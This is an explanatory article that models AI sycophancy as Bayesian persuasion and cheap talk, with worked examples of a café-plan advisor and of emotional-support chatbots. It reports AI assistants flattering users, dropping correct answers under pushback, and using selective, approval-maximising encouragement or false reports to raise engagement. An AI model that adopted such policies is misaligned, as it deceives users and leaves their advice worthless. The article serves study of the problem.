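# Bayesian persuasion and information design as a model of AI sycophancy

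## Background: sycophancy, agreement tests and the sender-receiver model

In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to shift what it says toward a user's views or wishes in ways the evidence does not support. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing. Developers then adjust the models using people's judgments of which replies are better, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable reply to a correct one.

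Bayesian persuasion is a model from economics in which one person tries to change another's action only by controlling what information reaches her. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that he can succeed, within limits they stated exactly, even when she reasons perfectly and knows that he chose the information for his own benefit.

An assistant often has information that bears on a user's question, the user acts on the reply, and training has favoured replies that people like. An economist would call the assistant a sender and the user a receiver. Treating them this way lets us ask how much the user can still learn from what the assistant says, which counts of agreement don't measure.

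### What counts as sycophancy

Suppose a user writes that she is leaving her job to open a café on her street, shares a projection that she will break even in three months, and asks what the assistant thinks. The projection leaves out rent. The assistant could please her by falsely saying that the figures are complete and three months is realistic. It could praise her as a born entrepreneur and hardly discuss the café. Or it could point out that the street is busy and has no other café, without mentioning the rent. Everything in that last reply is true, but it makes her more confident in a plan that her figures don't support.

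Researchers use the word for all of these behaviours, but they have studied some more than others. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted them by the behaviours they covered, with some papers covering several. Forty-four dealt with an assistant that openly contradicts a correct answer to side with a user's error. Twelve dealt with praise for the user's abilities, character or work. Sixteen covered framing, hedging, selective evidence or missing alternatives that favour the user's opinion without endorsing it. Eleven covered an assistant that carries on without correcting a flawed premise, as in the café reply that doesn't mention the rent.

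The same team asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The experts rated subtle ways of siding with a user's position about as sycophantic as open ones (averages of 1.20 and 1.13). They rated subtle deference to the user as a person, such as a respectful tone or softened feedback, as much less sycophantic than explicit forms such as flattery (0.14 and 1.15). Experts disagreed considerably about individual behaviours, so the averages are a better guide to the view of the field than to that of any one researcher.

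In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain. Ye and colleagues leave out the motive, because experimenters can seldom observe intent, and treat sycophancy as a pattern in an AI model's output. The definition above does the same. A sender in an economic model has aims, but one can use the economic model to predict an assistant's replies, or to work out what a user should conclude from them, without assuming that the assistant intends anything.

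Some evidence on how common sycophancy is comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and selected those in which people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier then checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. These are a developer's figures for its own product, and they depend on the classifier's threshold for sycophancy.

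### How an agreement test works

Most researchers use prepared questions instead of real conversations. The simplest test puts an opinion into the user's message and measures the agreement rate, which is the fraction of replies that endorse that opinion.

This kind of test dates from early work on sycophancy and is still in use. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) draws 300 items from each of three question sets, which cover philosophy, language-processing research and US politics. Each item gives a short profile of a user with an opinion, then asks a question with fixed answers. The model's choice counts as sycophantic if it matches the profile. The political items have 141 conservative profiles and 159 liberal ones, so a model with steady political leanings of its own would match roughly half of them.

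A more careful test compares answers to the same question with and without the user's view. Suppose an assistant calls an essay persuasive in 40 of 100 neutral requests, and in 65 of 100 requests where the user has said that she likes it. The agreement rate is 65 percent, of which her opinion added 25 percentage points.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave this design its standard form. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and two versions of Claude. In one experiment they asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, first with no hint of what the user thought. They then repeated the request with a line such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument", or with a statement that the user had or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the neutral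 one. The feedback sycophancy score is how often it was more positive when the user seemed to favour the text, minus how often it was when she seemed not to. The assistants tended to comment more positively when the user seemed to like the text and more negatively when she seemed to dislike it, even though the text was the same.

Their other tests had correct answers to compare against:

- For factual questions, they added a hesitant opinion ("I think the answer is …, but I'm really not sure") and measured the change in accuracy. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27 percent, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the most robust.
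- They let the assistant answer and then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet, using only poems that the assistant could attribute correctly when asked. They counted the replies that repeated the wrong name and never gave the right one, and found many.

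The effect persists in the models that have since replaced those assistants. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) ran a paired test on 106 models, including recent Claude and GPT releases. The test covered 20 personal decisions, from a cat's name to a job offer, and used both options of every decision so that a model's own preference would cancel out. On average, models agreed 24 points more often when the user first stated a choice ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") than when the user only asked the question. The increase appeared in 105 of the 106 models.

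Another variant counts only correct answers that the model abandons. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly even when the options are swapped, and reports the share for which at least one stated wrong opinion flips the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, a single round of opinion flipped 32.8 percent.

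Much of the evidence on sycophancy comes from agreement tests, which are easy to run and repeat. However, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) points out that testing agreement with only one stance cannot distinguish sycophancy from a stable opinion.

### The assistant as sender, the user as receiver

The economic model breaks the café conversation into a few parts. The state is the unknown fact under discussion, here whether the plan is sound or unsound. The prior is the probability the user gives to "sound" before the assistant replies. The message is the reply, which for simplicity is either encouraging or discouraging. The disclosure policy, which economists also call a signalling scheme or an experiment, gives the probability of each message in each state. For example, an assistant might encourage every sound plan and half of the unsound ones.

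On reading the message, the user moves from her prior to a posterior, her new probability that the plan is sound. Bayes' rule says how far she should move:

posterior for "sound" = (prior for "sound" × chance of this message if sound) ÷ (overall chance of this message)

With a prior of 0.4 and the policy just described, the assistant encourages her with probability 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. An encouraging reply should raise her probability that the plan is sound to 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. A discouraging reply should lower it to zero, because this assistant never discourages a sound plan.

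The user and the assistant also have payoffs, which depend on what the user does and may depend on the state. The user gains if she opens a sound café or drops an unsound one. The assistant's payoff represents whatever its training rewarded. If training rewarded being liked, chosen or used again, the assistant has an approval payoff, which depends on how the user reacts.

Sharma and colleagues looked for such a payoff in the data developers train on. They took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. But the effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of winning a comparison by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped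 a reply to win.

They then examined the preference model behind Claude 2, a program that learns to predict such choices and scores replies during training. When a user held a mistaken belief, the model scored a well-written sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 percent of the time. So the reward in this case was a mixture of truth and agreement, and agreement counted most where the truth was hard to check.

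OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, encountered sycophancy on a large scale in 2025. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April and had to withdraw it four days later, after the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

It remains to say who moves when. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives the order:

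1. The sender chooses a disclosure policy.
2. The receiver observes which policy the sender chose.
3. Chance determines the state, with the probabilities in the prior.
4. The policy produces a message, given that state.
5. The receiver sees the message and updates her belief.
6. The receiver acts.

The first two steps assume commitment, which means that the sender fixes its disclosure policy before the state is known, and the receiver knows the policy. For an assistant, this would mean that how readily it encourages users is fixed before the user brings her plan, and that she knows how often it encourages bad plans. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the same set-up, including commitment, to evaluate language models as persuaders.

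### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the model with a trial. The prosecutor and the judge share a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If the judge's posterior for guilt is μ, her expected payoff is μ from convicting and 1 − μ from acquitting, so she convicts when μ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow break the tie in the prosecutor's favour by assuming she convicts.

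The prosecutor cannot lie about what he finds, because the law requires him to report the full outcome of his investigation. But he can design the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. In the model, he chooses how likely each outcome is for a guilty defendant and for an innocent one.

If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge stays at 0.3 and acquits everybody. The same happens if every investigation ends in a report of guilt, since a report that comes regardless of the facts carries no information. If the investigation reveals everything, she convicts the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor can do better than any of these by mixing. Let the report point to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for a fraction x of the innocent ones. After such a report the judge's posterior is

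0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7x)

which stays at or above 0.5 as long as x is no larger than 3/7. The prosecutor wants x as large as he can get it, so he chooses 3/7. Among 1,000 defendants the results look like this:

| | Report points to guilt | Report points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Innocent | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The judge convicts 600 defendants, or 60 percent, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. This is not an error, because half of the 600 are guilty, so on this evidence she does as well by convicting as by acquitting. But she reaches 700 just verdicts (300 convictions and 400 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so the investigation has not helped her.

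If the prosecutor's report pointed to guilt for half of the innocent instead of three in seven, the judge's posterior would drop to 0.46 and she would convict nobody. He also would not want an investigation that cleared some of the guilty, since he would lose those convictions and weaken the reports that point to guilt. If "guilty" stands for "sound plan" and "the judge convicts" for "the user approves", the same numbers describe an assistant that encourages every sound plan and three in seven of the unsound ones.

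The limit of 60 percent comes from a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. The receiver's posteriors, weighted by how often each one occurs, must average to her prior. In the trial the judge ends at 0 with probability 0.4 and at 0.5 with probability 0.6, and

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

as it should. Since every conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5, a conviction rate above 60 percent would push the average above 0.3, which no investigation can do. The sender can spread the receiver's beliefs out, some higher and some lower, but cannot raise them on average.

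Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved the converse, that every set of posteriors averaging to the prior results from some disclosure policy. In the policy they construct, the probability of a message in a given state is the posterior for that state times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior for that state. For an innocent defendant and a report of guilt, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7, which is 3/7 again. A sender can therefore start with the beliefs it wants to produce and work back to a policy.

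All of this depends on the sender being committed to its policy. A prosecutor who could misreport would announce guilt even when his evidence pointed to innocence, and a judge who expected this would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with examples of senders who are held to their policies. In the United States, Brady v. Maryland obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the rest. Researchers must register the design of a clinical trial before they enrol a patient. A school can commit through its grading policy, and Kamenica notes that it may already know every student's ability, so a sender need not be ignorant of the state. If the sender cannot commit, as may be true of an AI assistant, the model still gives an upper bound on what the sender could gain from any form of communication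 with the same rational receiver.

The receiver's knowledge of the policy matters just as much. A judge who takes the prosecutor's reports at face value would be certain of guilt after the 60 percent of reports in which he claims guilt and certain of innocence after the rest, so her average belief in guilt would be 0.6, twice the true rate. The prosecutor would not need a carefully designed investigation to persuade her, because he could convict every defendant by always reporting guilt.

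Information design extends persuasion from one receiver to many, who may have their own information and whose choices may affect one another. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, treat Bayesian persuasion as the case with a single receiver. The designer does not change the available actions or payoffs, and influences behaviour only by choosing what each receiver learns, in public or in private.

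## The persuasion view: a fixed policy that reveals what wins approval

Through training, a developer settles how an assistant will respond before any particular user arrives. The resulting rule gives the probability of each reply to each prompt, and the assistant applies it to millions of people, some with good plans and some with bad ones. In the persuasion model, this rule is a disclosure policy. If training selects the rule for the approval it gets from users, the prosecutor's solution is a reasonable first guess at what training will produce.

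The usual mathematical description of this training has a similar shape. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an assistant against a preference model like the one behind Claude 2. They look for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

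Distance measures how far the probabilities of replies have moved from their old values, and a larger β gives reward more weight relative to distance. The best policy multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose a model endorses a user's mistaken belief 30 percent of the time before this training, and every endorsement scores one point more than every correction. With β = 1, endorsements rise to about 54 percent, and with β = 2, to about 76 percent. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases endorsement exactly when endorsing replies have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than correcting ones. They also show that the effect is very small if the starting model almost never endorsed the error.

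The reward can directly include approval from real users. OpenAI reports that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also tests promising models on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

The persuasion model fits AI assistants imperfectly because its receiver knows the sender's policy, and users cannot look up an assistant's policy. They might learn from experience how far to trust its praise. Kamenica points to work by Best and Quigley on when a sender's concern for its reputation can replace commitment, but whether that works for AI assistants is in dispute. RLHF also scores replies one at a time, so it would find the limit on false praise only if the raters had learned to discount praise. Approval may also depend less on agreement than the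 model assumes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that preferred replies were only modestly more agreeable than rejected ones.

### The policy that wins the most approval

The café owner's prior that the plan is sound is p, and she approves of the reply only if her posterior reaches a threshold t. The assistant's payoff is 1 if she approves and 0 if she doesn't. We assume for now that p is below t, so she would not approve without new information.

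Two messages are enough for the analysis, even though real replies are paragraphs long. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender loses nothing by merging all the messages that lead to the same action into a single recommendation. Here the recommendations are "encourage" and "discourage", and she approves only after "encourage".

The assistant should encourage every sound plan, just as the prosecutor's report points to guilt for every guilty defendant. Let q be the probability that it encourages an unsound plan. After an encouraging reply, the user's posterior is

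p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)

and the assistant wants q as high as possible without pushing this below t. Setting the posterior equal to t and solving gives

q = p(1 − t) ÷ ((1 − p)t)

The share of users who approve is p + (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p/t. Bayes plausibility rules out a higher share. Every approval requires a posterior of at least t, so the approval rate times t cannot exceed p.

With p = 0.6 and t = 0.8, q is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or 0.375. Among 1,000 such users, 600 have sound plans and 400 have unsound ones. The assistant encourages all 600 and 150 of the 400, so 750 people approve. An honest assistant would win 600 approvals, and one that encouraged everybody would win none.

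If the same users require a posterior of 0.9, q falls to about 0.17 and the approval rate to about 67 percent. False encouragement is believable only if enough sound plans receive the same encouragement, four for each unsound plan at a threshold of 0.8 and nine at 0.9.

### Confident users and doubters

When p is at or above t, the user approves by default, and news can change her decision only by making her disapprove. The assistant therefore encourages her regardless of what it knows. It could share some facts without losing her approval, as long as her posterior never fell below t, but those facts would never change her decision. A user who is 85 percent sure and needs to be 80 percent sure hears the same encouragement whether or not her plan is sound.

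Doubters get more honest advice, whether their doubt takes the form of a low prior or a high threshold:

| Prior p | Threshold t | Unsound plans encouraged (q) | Users who approve (p/t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 58% | 87.5% |
| 0.8 or more | 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 17% | 67% |

The share of unsound plans that receive encouragement rises continuously as the user's prior approaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a user whose prior is 0.79 hears encouragement for 94 percent of unsound plans.

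The persuasion view predicts that models will agree more often with more confident users, and agreement tests have found results in that direction. In Parikh's test, models agreed more often with users who said they had settled on an option than with users who only asked about it. The persuasion view explains this difference if users who have settled are more confident, but a habit of agreeing with whatever the user says would also explain it.

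The model also predicts that the assistant's criticism is more trustworthy than its praise. A user who hears discouragement can be certain that her plan is unsound, whereas encouragement makes her only just confident enough to approve it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that if the sender's best policy ever leads the receiver to take the action the sender likes least, the receiver is then certain that the action is right.

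### What the advice is worth to the user

So far t has been the threshold for approving of a reply. Suppose it is also the threshold for acting. A sound café would earn the user $20,000, an unsound one would lose her $80,000, and not opening leaves her where she is. She should then open only if the probability of success is at least 0.8. With a prior of 0.6, her average result is:

- With no advice, she doesn't open, and gets $0.
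- With honest advice, she opens only if the plan is sound, and averages 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000.
- With the approval-maximising policy, she opens after every encouraging reply. She averages 0.6 × $20,000 − 0.15 × $80,000 = $0.

Like the judge, she gains nothing from the advice, because each encouraging reply only makes her indifferent between going ahead and not. Of every thousand cafés, 400 are bad, and she avoids 250 of those. Without advice she would have avoided all 400.

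Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in selling. A car salesman may tell some buyers that a model is wrong for them because this makes the others more willing to believe him. If he chooses his information well, the remaining buyers are only just willing to buy, and he gets all the benefit the information could have brought them.

A confident user, with a prior of 0.9, also loses. She would open without advice, averaging $10,000. Honest advice would raise her average to $18,000 because she would drop the bad plans, but the approval-maximising assistant leaves it unchanged.

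However, a user who knows the policy never does worse than she would with no advice, since she could always ignore it. The advice can leave her worse off only if she misjudges the policy. If our first user, with her prior of 0.6, took every encouraging reply at face value, the assistant could encourage every plan, and she would lose $20,000 on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly say that if persuasion systematically harms the people it is aimed at, this suggests that those people's rationality is limited. Persuasion of an informed user can therefore explain why a sycophantic assistant's advice is worthless, but not why someone would have been better off never asking for it.

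She could do better by being harder to please. Suppose she will open at 0.8 but can convince the assistant's developer that she approves only at 0.9. The assistant then encourages a sixth of the unsound plans instead of three eighths, and she averages about $6,700. *Information Bargaining* (2025) analyses a receiver who moves first by announcing how well the sender must treat her before she will cooperate. Refusing for a while can force the sender to reveal more. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who could commit to approving only when certain would force full disclosure.

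Her announcement works only if she keeps to it, but after an encouraging reply brings her belief to 0.85, she would rather open the café. One user's refusals are also unlikely to change a policy that a developer trained on the reactions of millions, so this better describes what users could achieve together than what any of them could achieve alone.

### The concave envelope

The formula for q covers a user who either approves or doesn't. Kamenica and Gentzkow use a graph that also handles other kinds of approval. The horizontal axis shows the user's posterior, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the assistant's payoff at that posterior. For the café owner, the graph is a step, with a payoff of 0 below t and 1 from t onwards.

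A policy that moves the user to one of two posteriors corresponds to a straight line between two points on the graph, one on each side of the prior. The line's height at the prior is the policy's average payoff, because the posteriors must average to the prior, which fixes how often each occurs. The best policy corresponds to the line that is highest at the prior.

The concave envelope collects these best lines for every prior. It is the lowest curve that stays on or above the graph and never bends upward. For the step, it rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of t, then stays flat. When t = 0.8, its height at a prior of 0.6 is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, the approval rate found earlier. The best policy produces the posteriors at the two ends of the line, 0 and 0.8. The vertical gap between the envelope and the graph is the assistant's gain over saying nothing. Here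 the gap is 0.75 at a prior of 0.6 and zero from 0.8 upwards.

The method is older than the persuasion model. Kamenica traces it to Aumann and Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s while working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where they studied whether American negotiating strategy might reveal something about the US arsenal to the Russians.

The assistant's best policy depends on the curvature of the graph. If approval rises at an increasing rate as the user becomes more confident, honesty earns the most approval. For example, if approval is the square of the posterior, a user who starts at 0.6 gives 0.36 when she learns nothing and an average of 0.6 when she learns the truth. If approval rises at a decreasing rate, the assistant does best to reveal nothing. With the square root, the same user gives about 0.77 when she learns nothing and still averages 0.6 when she learns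 the truth.

### When approval rises in proportion to confidence

Approval that is linear in the posterior lies between these cases. Suppose the user's rating out of ten is ten times her posterior that the plan is sound. With a prior of 0.6, an assistant that reveals nothing gets 6 from every user. An honest one gets 10 from the 60 percent with sound plans and 0 from the rest, which averages 6. The policy with q = 0.375 gets 8 from 75 percent of users and 0 from the others, which also averages 6.

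Every policy gets the same average rating, because that average is ten times the average posterior, which always equals the prior. The graph of rating against posterior is a straight line, so it is its own concave envelope. The assistant therefore neither gains nor loses from sycophancy when the user knows its policy.

This makes the linear case a useful check on explanations of sycophancy. If ratings rise in proportion to confidence and flattery still earns higher ratings, something outside the basic model must explain it. The most likely explanation is that users don't take the assistant's policy into account. A user who believed every encouraging reply would rate each one 10, so the assistant would earn the highest ratings by encouraging everyone.

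The user may also start with the wrong prior. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, begin with a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy and can run a trial of it first. In their example, no trial helps the politician if the two share a prior, but one might if their priors differ. In the café example, if the user's prior is 0.6 but the true rate of success for plans like hers is 0.3, honest advice would earn an average rating of 3, while empty encouragement would earn 6. If the true rate is 0.9, honest advice would earn an average of 9. With only two states, the assistant therefore does best to tell an overconfident user nothing and an underconfident one everything. With more states, Kamenica reports that a sender can almost always gain by revealing something, even to a receiver whose mistake already favours him.

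With a thumbs-up button, a user's approval looks more like a step function of their posterior than a linear one. But one policy has to serve many users with different thresholds, so the assistant's average payoff at a given posterior is the share of users whose threshold is at or below it. If thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this share would equal the posterior, and the linear result would apply again even though each user either approved or didn't. The persuasion explanation therefore works best if many users have similar thresholds or if the assistant can adjust to each user.

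Suppose that half of users need a posterior of 0.7 and half need 0.9, all with a prior of 0.6. A policy aimed at the easier group would win 86 percent of that half, or 43 percent of everyone. One aimed at the sceptics wins 67 percent of both groups. The assistant should aim at the sceptics, and the easier users get better advice than they would have got on their own. (If four fifths of users were easy to please, it would do slightly better by writing the sceptics off.)

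This protection disappears once the assistant can tell the groups apart, because it can then give users who are easier to persuade the weaker advice that is enough for them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This is consistent with the argument, although a profile could have this effect without the model inferring anyone's threshold.

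In practice, rewards depend on both approval and accuracy, as Sharma and colleagues found in the preference data they studied. We can add this to the café model by having the assistant lose an amount c whenever a user approves an unsound plan. If c is less than 1, the assistant still gains from that approval, so its best policy is the same as before. If c is greater than 1, its best policy is complete honesty.

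Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbyist behaves similarly. He funds a study for a politician who wants the best policy for society. The lobbyist's own ideal is a weighted average of that policy and a fixed target. If the weight on the socially best policy is above one half, he funds a study that reveals everything. If it is below one half, he funds nothing, and at exactly one half, all studies are equally good for him. RLHF is less abrupt because it penalises distance from the starting model, so a small difference in reward produces a small shift in behaviour.

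### Emotional-support chatbots

Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, apply Bayesian persuasion directly to chatbots that offer emotional support, such as Replika and Character.ai. Their paper, which they label research in progress, concludes that a chatbot's deception does not necessarily make its users worse off.

The state in the model is the user's emotional condition. With probability p it is bad, meaning that she needs support, and otherwise it is good. The developer chooses the chatbot's policy during training. The chatbot knows the user's state and tells her that it is either bad or good, and she then decides whether to continue the conversation. The chatbot gets 1 if she continues and 0 if she stops. The user gets 1 − x if she continues when her state is bad, x if she stops when it is good, and 0 otherwise. She therefore continues when her posterior probability that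 her state is bad is at least x.

Apart from the labels, this is the approval problem with x in place of t. When p is below x, the chatbot always reports a bad state to users who are in one, and it has probability p(1 − x) ÷ ((1 − p)x) of reporting a bad state to a user who is fine. A fraction p/x of users engage. As with the café, users who are harder to convince get more truthful reports.

The user's average payoff under this policy is (1 − p)x, the same as she would get from a silent chatbot, which she would never engage with. Pahuja and colleagues therefore conclude that the deception increases engagement without reducing users' expected payoff.

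The comparison with silence is correct, but they apply it to honesty as well. Their baseline is a chatbot that either sends no signals or always signals truthfully, and they assume that in both cases the user never engages. A truthful chatbot would in fact tell users in a bad state that they need support. Those users would believe it and engage, and their payoff would rise. Honest advice is worth p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x to the user, which is more than silence by p(1 − x). With p = 0.6 and x = 0.8, the outcomes are:

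| Chatbot's policy | Users who engage | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% | 0.32 |
| Honest reports | 60% | 0.44 |
| Engagement-maximising reports | 75% | 0.32 |

The deceptive chatbot gets 15 percentage points more engagement than an honest one, but the user loses 0.12, the whole value of the advice. This matches the café owner's loss of $12,000 out of the $100,000 that separates success from failure, because the two problems are the same. The paper's claim holds only if the deceptive chatbot is compared with one that tells users nothing.

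One of their policy conclusions also conflicts with their own formula. They write that misrepresentation is most pronounced, and that oversight may matter most, when users have a low prior of needing support relative to their threshold. But as they point out earlier in the paper, the probability of a false report rises with the prior p and falls with the threshold x. It is therefore greatest for users who already half believe they need help and need little convincing.

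Pahuja and colleagues then give the user a private signal about her own condition, which is correct with probability α. The chatbot cannot see this signal, so its reports must convince even a user who feels fine. This lowers the rate of false reports to (1 − α)/α of its earlier value. They conclude that self-awareness protects users against manipulation but leaves their average payoff unchanged.

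The first conclusion follows from the model, but the second does not. With p = 0.6 and x = 0.8 as before, and a private signal that is right 60 percent of the time, the chatbot gives a false report to 25 percent of the users who are fine, down from 37.5 percent. The user's average payoff rises from 0.32 to 0.36, a third of the way to the payoff from honest reports. The paper's formula for engagement is also wrong. It gives 50 percent here, less than the 60 percent an honest chatbot would get, but the policy it describes produces 70 percent. The corrected extension is a stronger argument for self-knowledge than the one in the paper.

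Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, use honesty as the benchmark in a related problem. A user asks an AI agent how confident it is about a task, then either pays it a fee to do the work or does the work herself. The agent earns the fee whether or not it succeeds. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and the agent has a reputation to protect, so this is not persuasion with commitment. When they put a language model in the agent's role, its distorted confidence reports eliminated 68 percent of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71 percent came from information missing from the reports, which the user could not have recovered however well she understood the agent. In the persuasion model, the user already understands the policy perfectly, so her entire loss comes from missing information.

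## The cheap-talk view: an assistant that cannot commit and wants to be believed

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses cheap talk instead of Bayesian persuasion to model language models, because an assistant reads the user's plan before it replies and the user cannot hold it to a rule it adopted earlier. In cheap talk, the sender's messages are costless, the sender cannot commit, and the receiver cannot check the sender's claims.

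The café owner has a prior of 0.6 and approves only if her belief reaches 0.8. With commitment, the assistant won her approval 75 percent of the time. Without it, she would expect an assistant that gains only from approval to encourage every plan, so its encouragement would leave her belief at 0.6 and she would never approve.

### A fixed policy and a known policy

Training fixes the assistant's policy before any conversation starts, as the persuasion view assumes, but persuasion also requires the user to know the policy. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) distinguishes these two conditions and notes that, in practice, a receiver can hardly check whether a sender follows its announced policy.

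Whether users know the assistant's policy matters more than whether that policy is fixed. Suppose a developer releases an assistant that encourages every sound plan and 37.5 percent of unsound ones, and users trust it just enough to approve. The developer then trains the next version on their approvals. If that version encourages half of the unsound plans, approval rises from 75 to 80 percent, because users can't see the change and react as before. Users who knew about the change would be only 75 percent sure that an encouraged plan was sound, and would stop approving. Further rounds of training increase false encouragement until users notice and stop believing it. This is the same outcome as in cheap talk, even though each version's policy was fixed while it was in use.

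Users may not need to know the whole policy, though. In *Credible Persuasion* (2022), the receiver knows only how often the sender sends each message. A policy is credible if the sender cannot gain by changing it in a way that keeps those frequencies the same. The café assistant's policy is credible in this sense. If everyone knew that it encouraged 75 percent of plans like hers, it could only shift encouragement from one plan to another, which would gain it nothing because approval is worth the same whether or not the plan is sound. A used-car seller in the paper does gain from such a swap. So a reliable public count of encouraging replies could largely replace commitment, as long as the assistant's payoff depends only on approval.

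### Evidence the user can check

Assistants also quote leases, link to studies and show calculations, which users can check. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) splits commitment into three parts: the receiver sees what investigation the sender carries out, the sender discloses everything it finds, and the sender cannot fake a finding. The paper's model keeps only the third part. The sender investigates in private and shows whichever results it likes, and the receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run.

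In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer adopts it only if she is at least 75 percent sure that it is good. If the seller could fully commit, she would adopt it two thirds of the time. Suppose instead that the seller tests the product in private and, after each test, has an even chance of being able to run another. The seller picks a test that passes every good product and 20 percent of bad ones, repeats it as often as possible, and shows the customer one pass if there is one.

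If she took that pass at face value, she would be 83 percent sure the product is good. She knows the seller may be hiding failures, so she lowers that to exactly 75 percent and adopts. As under full commitment, a third of bad products end up with a pass to show, and the seller wins two thirds of the time. Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender that cares only about the receiver's action can always match the persuasion payoff in some equilibrium if it can run at least one test.

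The proviso matters for assistants, which often have no evidence to offer. The customer must reject when the seller is silent, or sellers with bad results would stay silent. She therefore also rejects good products that the seller had no chance to test. If sellers have nothing to show 10 percent of the time, the same strategy wins 60 percent of customers instead of 67 percent.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) gives the sender slightly more commitment and reaches a less favourable result. The sender publicly commits to one test and can then run others in secret, much as a drug company registers some trials and not others. If the receiver makes a yes-or-no decision, as the judge does in the trial example, the sender can still get its full persuasion payoff. A judge who is only just willing to convict already does what the prosecutor wants, so the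 prosecutor has no reason to run more tests.

Graded decisions are different. Suppose a user will invest $0, $2,000 or $3,000. She invests $2,000 once she is one-third sure that the plan is sound and $3,000 once she is two-thirds sure, and the sender wants her to invest as much as possible. If her prior is below one third, the best committed policy sometimes leaves her exactly one-third sure. The sender then wants to run a secret test that settles the question and show her the result only if the plan is sound. A user who expects this treats the lack of a second result as bad news and no longer invests $2,000. Here a 50% chance that the sender can run one secret test is enough to rule out the persuasion payoff.

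The damage comes from the receiver's uncertainty about the number of secret tests. If she knew that number, the sender could run that many uninformative tests and show her all of them, which would prove that it was hiding nothing.

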